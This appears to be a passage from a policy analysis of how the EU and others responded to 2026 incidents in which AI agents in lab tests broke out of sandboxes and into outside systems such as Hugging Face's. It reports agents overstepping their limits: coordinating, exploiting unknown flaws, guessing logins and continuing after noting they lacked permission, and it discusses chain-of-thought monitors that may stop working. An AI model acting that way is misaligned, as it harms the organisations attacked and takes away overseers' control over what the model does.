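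The test was also badly set up. It contained impossible tasks, connected all the sandboxes to one server and ran without monitors or the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that adding the instructions and scaffold of its public ChatGPT product could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test. The model weights were the same either way, so a large part of the danger depended on the surrounding software.

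Other incidents that summer have simpler explanations that don't depend on large groups of agents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model found information online and guessed login details that it had judged to be within the scope of the test. A model that keeps looking for a way in will sometimes break into a real company's systems if the test leaves them within reach, and long reasoning may make it more persistent. Correctly limiting which systems the models could reach would probably have prevented both incidents.

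In October Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, mentioned incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* adds that the agents had attacked European, Australian and American sites.

### Was it an ordinary security failure?

Much of the record supports a less alarming reading. OpenAI gave many workloads the same password to a server with serious flaws, let a suspicious run continue and didn't pass warnings to the people in charge. Security teams have made such mistakes for decades and know how to fix them. No one intended an attack, either. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law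 enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The counterargument is that this attack came from the company's own test and no person directed it, whereas an ordinary failure lets in an outside attacker. Agents that were supposed to be unconnected divided up the work, found previously unknown flaws and continued after writing that they had no permission. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity for Planned Obsolescence, agrees and adds that it "might be the last one we get".

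Both readings fit the facts, and better sandboxes are worth having under either, but the two have different implications outside the laboratory. A customer who hires an agent to work on the internet can't put it in a sealed sandbox, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out the monitors and the cautious instructions. OpenAI expects open models to reach similar ability soon. If that is right, a regulator who treats the events of July as one company's security lapse will have addressed the easier part of the problem. Hugging Face had to deal with the same damage whatever the agents were trying to achieve, so the absence of malice is only partly reassuring.

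### What Brussels did

The EU said little publicly in the first days, and the Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology firms, criticised its "silence". Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quotes this complaint and another from Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stronger oversight. Touzet argued that the first three to six months of enforcement would set the tone for years.

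On 31 July, the day after Anthropic's disclosure, senior Commission officials told reporters that both companies had informed them privately before going public. Foo reported for Reuters that the officials had not yet decided whether to follow up formally. The officials said the incidents showed why developers must monitor their systems. The same day, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office and a tool for employees of AI companies to report violations confidentially, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*.

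The EU began enforcing the AI Act's rules for AI models on 2 August. The AI Office can now request information, evaluate models and demand corrective steps from providers, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

The first formal requests for information followed later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to the 29th. Mätzler's firm represents providers in the EU, so he may have seen the letters themselves. They went out in two sets:

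- Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure their models, let independent outsiders test them and monitor their use after release.
- More than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data had to supply them and explain how they comply with copyright law.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model for ignoring such a request or answering it misleadingly. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk up to €600 million.

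In September the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to report an earlier incident. In May, OpenAI's models had left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission regarded reporting the incident as compulsory.

For several weeks, the Commission didn't name any company that had received a request. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin, both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Punto Informatico reports that Virkkunen confirmed both investigations that day at a conference in Dublin, but Constantin notes that her speech named neither company.

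On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents, asking how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. Asked whether the companies had reported their incidents as the Act requires, Virkkunen said yes, according to ECO, but she also said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. OpenAI hadn't reported the RubyGems incident, so her answer can't have covered every case.

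According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the AI Office also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safeguards since the summer, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The last question bears on OpenAI's main new safeguard, a program that reads chains of thought. Researchers had warned since 2025 that these might stop being informative. If they do, a safeguard that would have worked in July 2026 could fail on a later model without any visible change.

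Fifteen weeks passed between OpenAI's public disclosure and the November questions. At a four-month doubling time, the length of task the best agents can complete would have grown by about 80% in that time. Requests for information are the usual first step, and Virkkunen said that formal investigations could follow. But the slow start also reflects limited capacity, as the whole AI Office has around 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The same story reports that the EU tested Claude Mythos after months of delay, which followed American export-control orders. An EU official admitted that this could happen again, and that Brussels might hesitate to use its full powers against American firms on which Europe depends.

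### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

The AI Act is mainly a product law. It applies to a provider that places a model on the EU market, but the agents in ExploitGym were part of an internal test. The dispute is about what happens when such a test harms someone outside.

The narrow reading rests on Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose model, makes a similar exception for models in research, development or prototyping. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that using its powers on unreleased models raises difficult questions. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also think the current rules don't cover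 the testing phase. They want to close the gap, partly by reviving the liability rules the Commission had dropped.

The Commission's broader reading draws on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. The duty to address risks from development would mean little if it began only after development ended. Article 55 also requires providers to report serious incidents and protect their models against security threats. The Commission told Soares that the obligations apply to the model's entire lifecycle, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

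Officials haven't always described this reading in the same way:

| Who | When the Act applies | What it would mean for the Hugging Face test |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission, to Soares | From the start of pre-training | OpenAI had to manage the risks of the test before anything went wrong |
| Thomas Regnier, Commission spokesman | From the testing phase, if a loss of control affects the EU market | The Commission can act because of the break-in |
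| A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico | Not during testing, but once the model gets out and affects the EU market | OpenAI's duties began when the agents got out |

The differences matter because the useful precautions come before an escape, and only the first version legally requires them. If the duties begin only when the agents get out, a company that ignored an alert on 27 June broke no rule that day, and the Act can be used to punish the result but not to require a better sandbox.

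The two models involved may have different legal positions. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's paid developer service. If the model was on sale in the EU in July, OpenAI already had duties under Article 55, and the test was not pre-release testing. The narrow reading is stronger for the internal research model, which did most of the damage but which OpenAI never intended to sell. The Commission could still argue that the two are legally one model if they came from the same large pre-training run, since its guidelines treat later training as work on the same model. OpenAI has said only that they are comparable in scale.

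The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, so the term poorly fits agents that reached another company's live servers by accident, even though those servers were a real-world setting.

On the text alone, the narrow reading seems better for a model that never reaches the market in any form, and the Commission's reading seems better for further tests of a model already on sale. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this. The Court would also have to consider that the attack on Hugging Face ended 20 days before the Commission could enforce these duties. The Commission would have to show an effect on the EU, which may be why it asked in November which incidents had occurred in Europe.

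Even if the Commission won, its strongest power, which is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, would hardly affect a model that nobody can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can also say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators spell out which precautions they can demand, such as cutting a model's internet access until its safety problems are solved. The Code of Practice may be a more practical basis for such demands, because OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it and so committed to reassessing their risks after a serious incident.

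Hugging Face or another victim could turn to other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data protection and product liability. Gori notes that under the Product Liability Directive, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. He asks whether that should be enough when a model escapes by itself, or whether a court should examine what the company did to prevent it. The second approach would be more useful because an escape is always unintended, so a defence based on intention would succeed however careless the company had been.

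### Which risk comes first?

In October, Virkkunen said the risks were concentrated mainly in cybersecurity for now, according to cash.ch. She warned of more serious risks in future, such as the use of highly capable models to develop biological weapons, or models falling into the hands of terrorists. That order fits the evidence fairly well. Break-ins had already happened in 2026, while the best controlled trial of AI help with laboratory work found no clear benefit for beginners, though it used models from mid-2025.

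The order reflects what is happening now, and the AI Office shouldn't decide where to put its effort on that basis alone. A much larger harm may deserve as much attention even if it is less likely. Hugging Face could repair its servers within days, but nobody can recall a pathogen, so safeguards against such harms have to exist before the first case.

Virkkunen was less patient with warnings from the industry that AI could wipe out humanity. She suggested that these might be partly marketing, and said a company that thinks its own system is very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market. That is a fair challenge to a company about to launch a product, but it doesn't address the summer's incidents, in which the model that did most of the damage wasn't for sale. She also saw a clear danger that competition would lead companies to release products they hadn't tested enough.

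### Responses outside the EU

President Trump firmly opposes regulating AI, so the US government relied on its existing powers and on companies' consent. The Federal Trade Commission opened a probe, and the White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies. Some lawmakers proposed requiring a "kill switch" that would let developers suspend or shut down a model in an emergency. Such a switch would have been of little use in July until the 19th, because OpenAI didn't yet know there was anything to shut down.

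Binding rules in the United States come from the states, and several states were investigating the incidents by November. California's SB 53 covers models that evade their developer's control, which describes the July agents well. But no published account of the Hugging Face attack describes casualties or damage close to the level in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer could at most treat the incident as evidence of what a stronger model might do. The European Code calls for signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach regardless of the harm it caused. The European threshold is more useful for learning from near misses, provided that companies report them.

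Incidents like this also cross borders. A test run by an American company can damage a server in Europe or Australia, where the regulator may have no access to the company's records. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed bringing the leading laboratories together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. A Commission spokesperson insisted at the same time that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The EU is also seeking a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU saw a better chance of an agreement after the American midterm elections in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Von der Leyen cautioned that any agreement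 would take time.

In an open letter that month, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to back an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada had proposed. They also wanted the AI Office to go beyond requesting information and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. Their most practical point was that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The summer's incidents strengthen that argument, because OpenAI's leaders misunderstood what their agents were doing until late July, and even an honest report from the company in early July would have been wrong.
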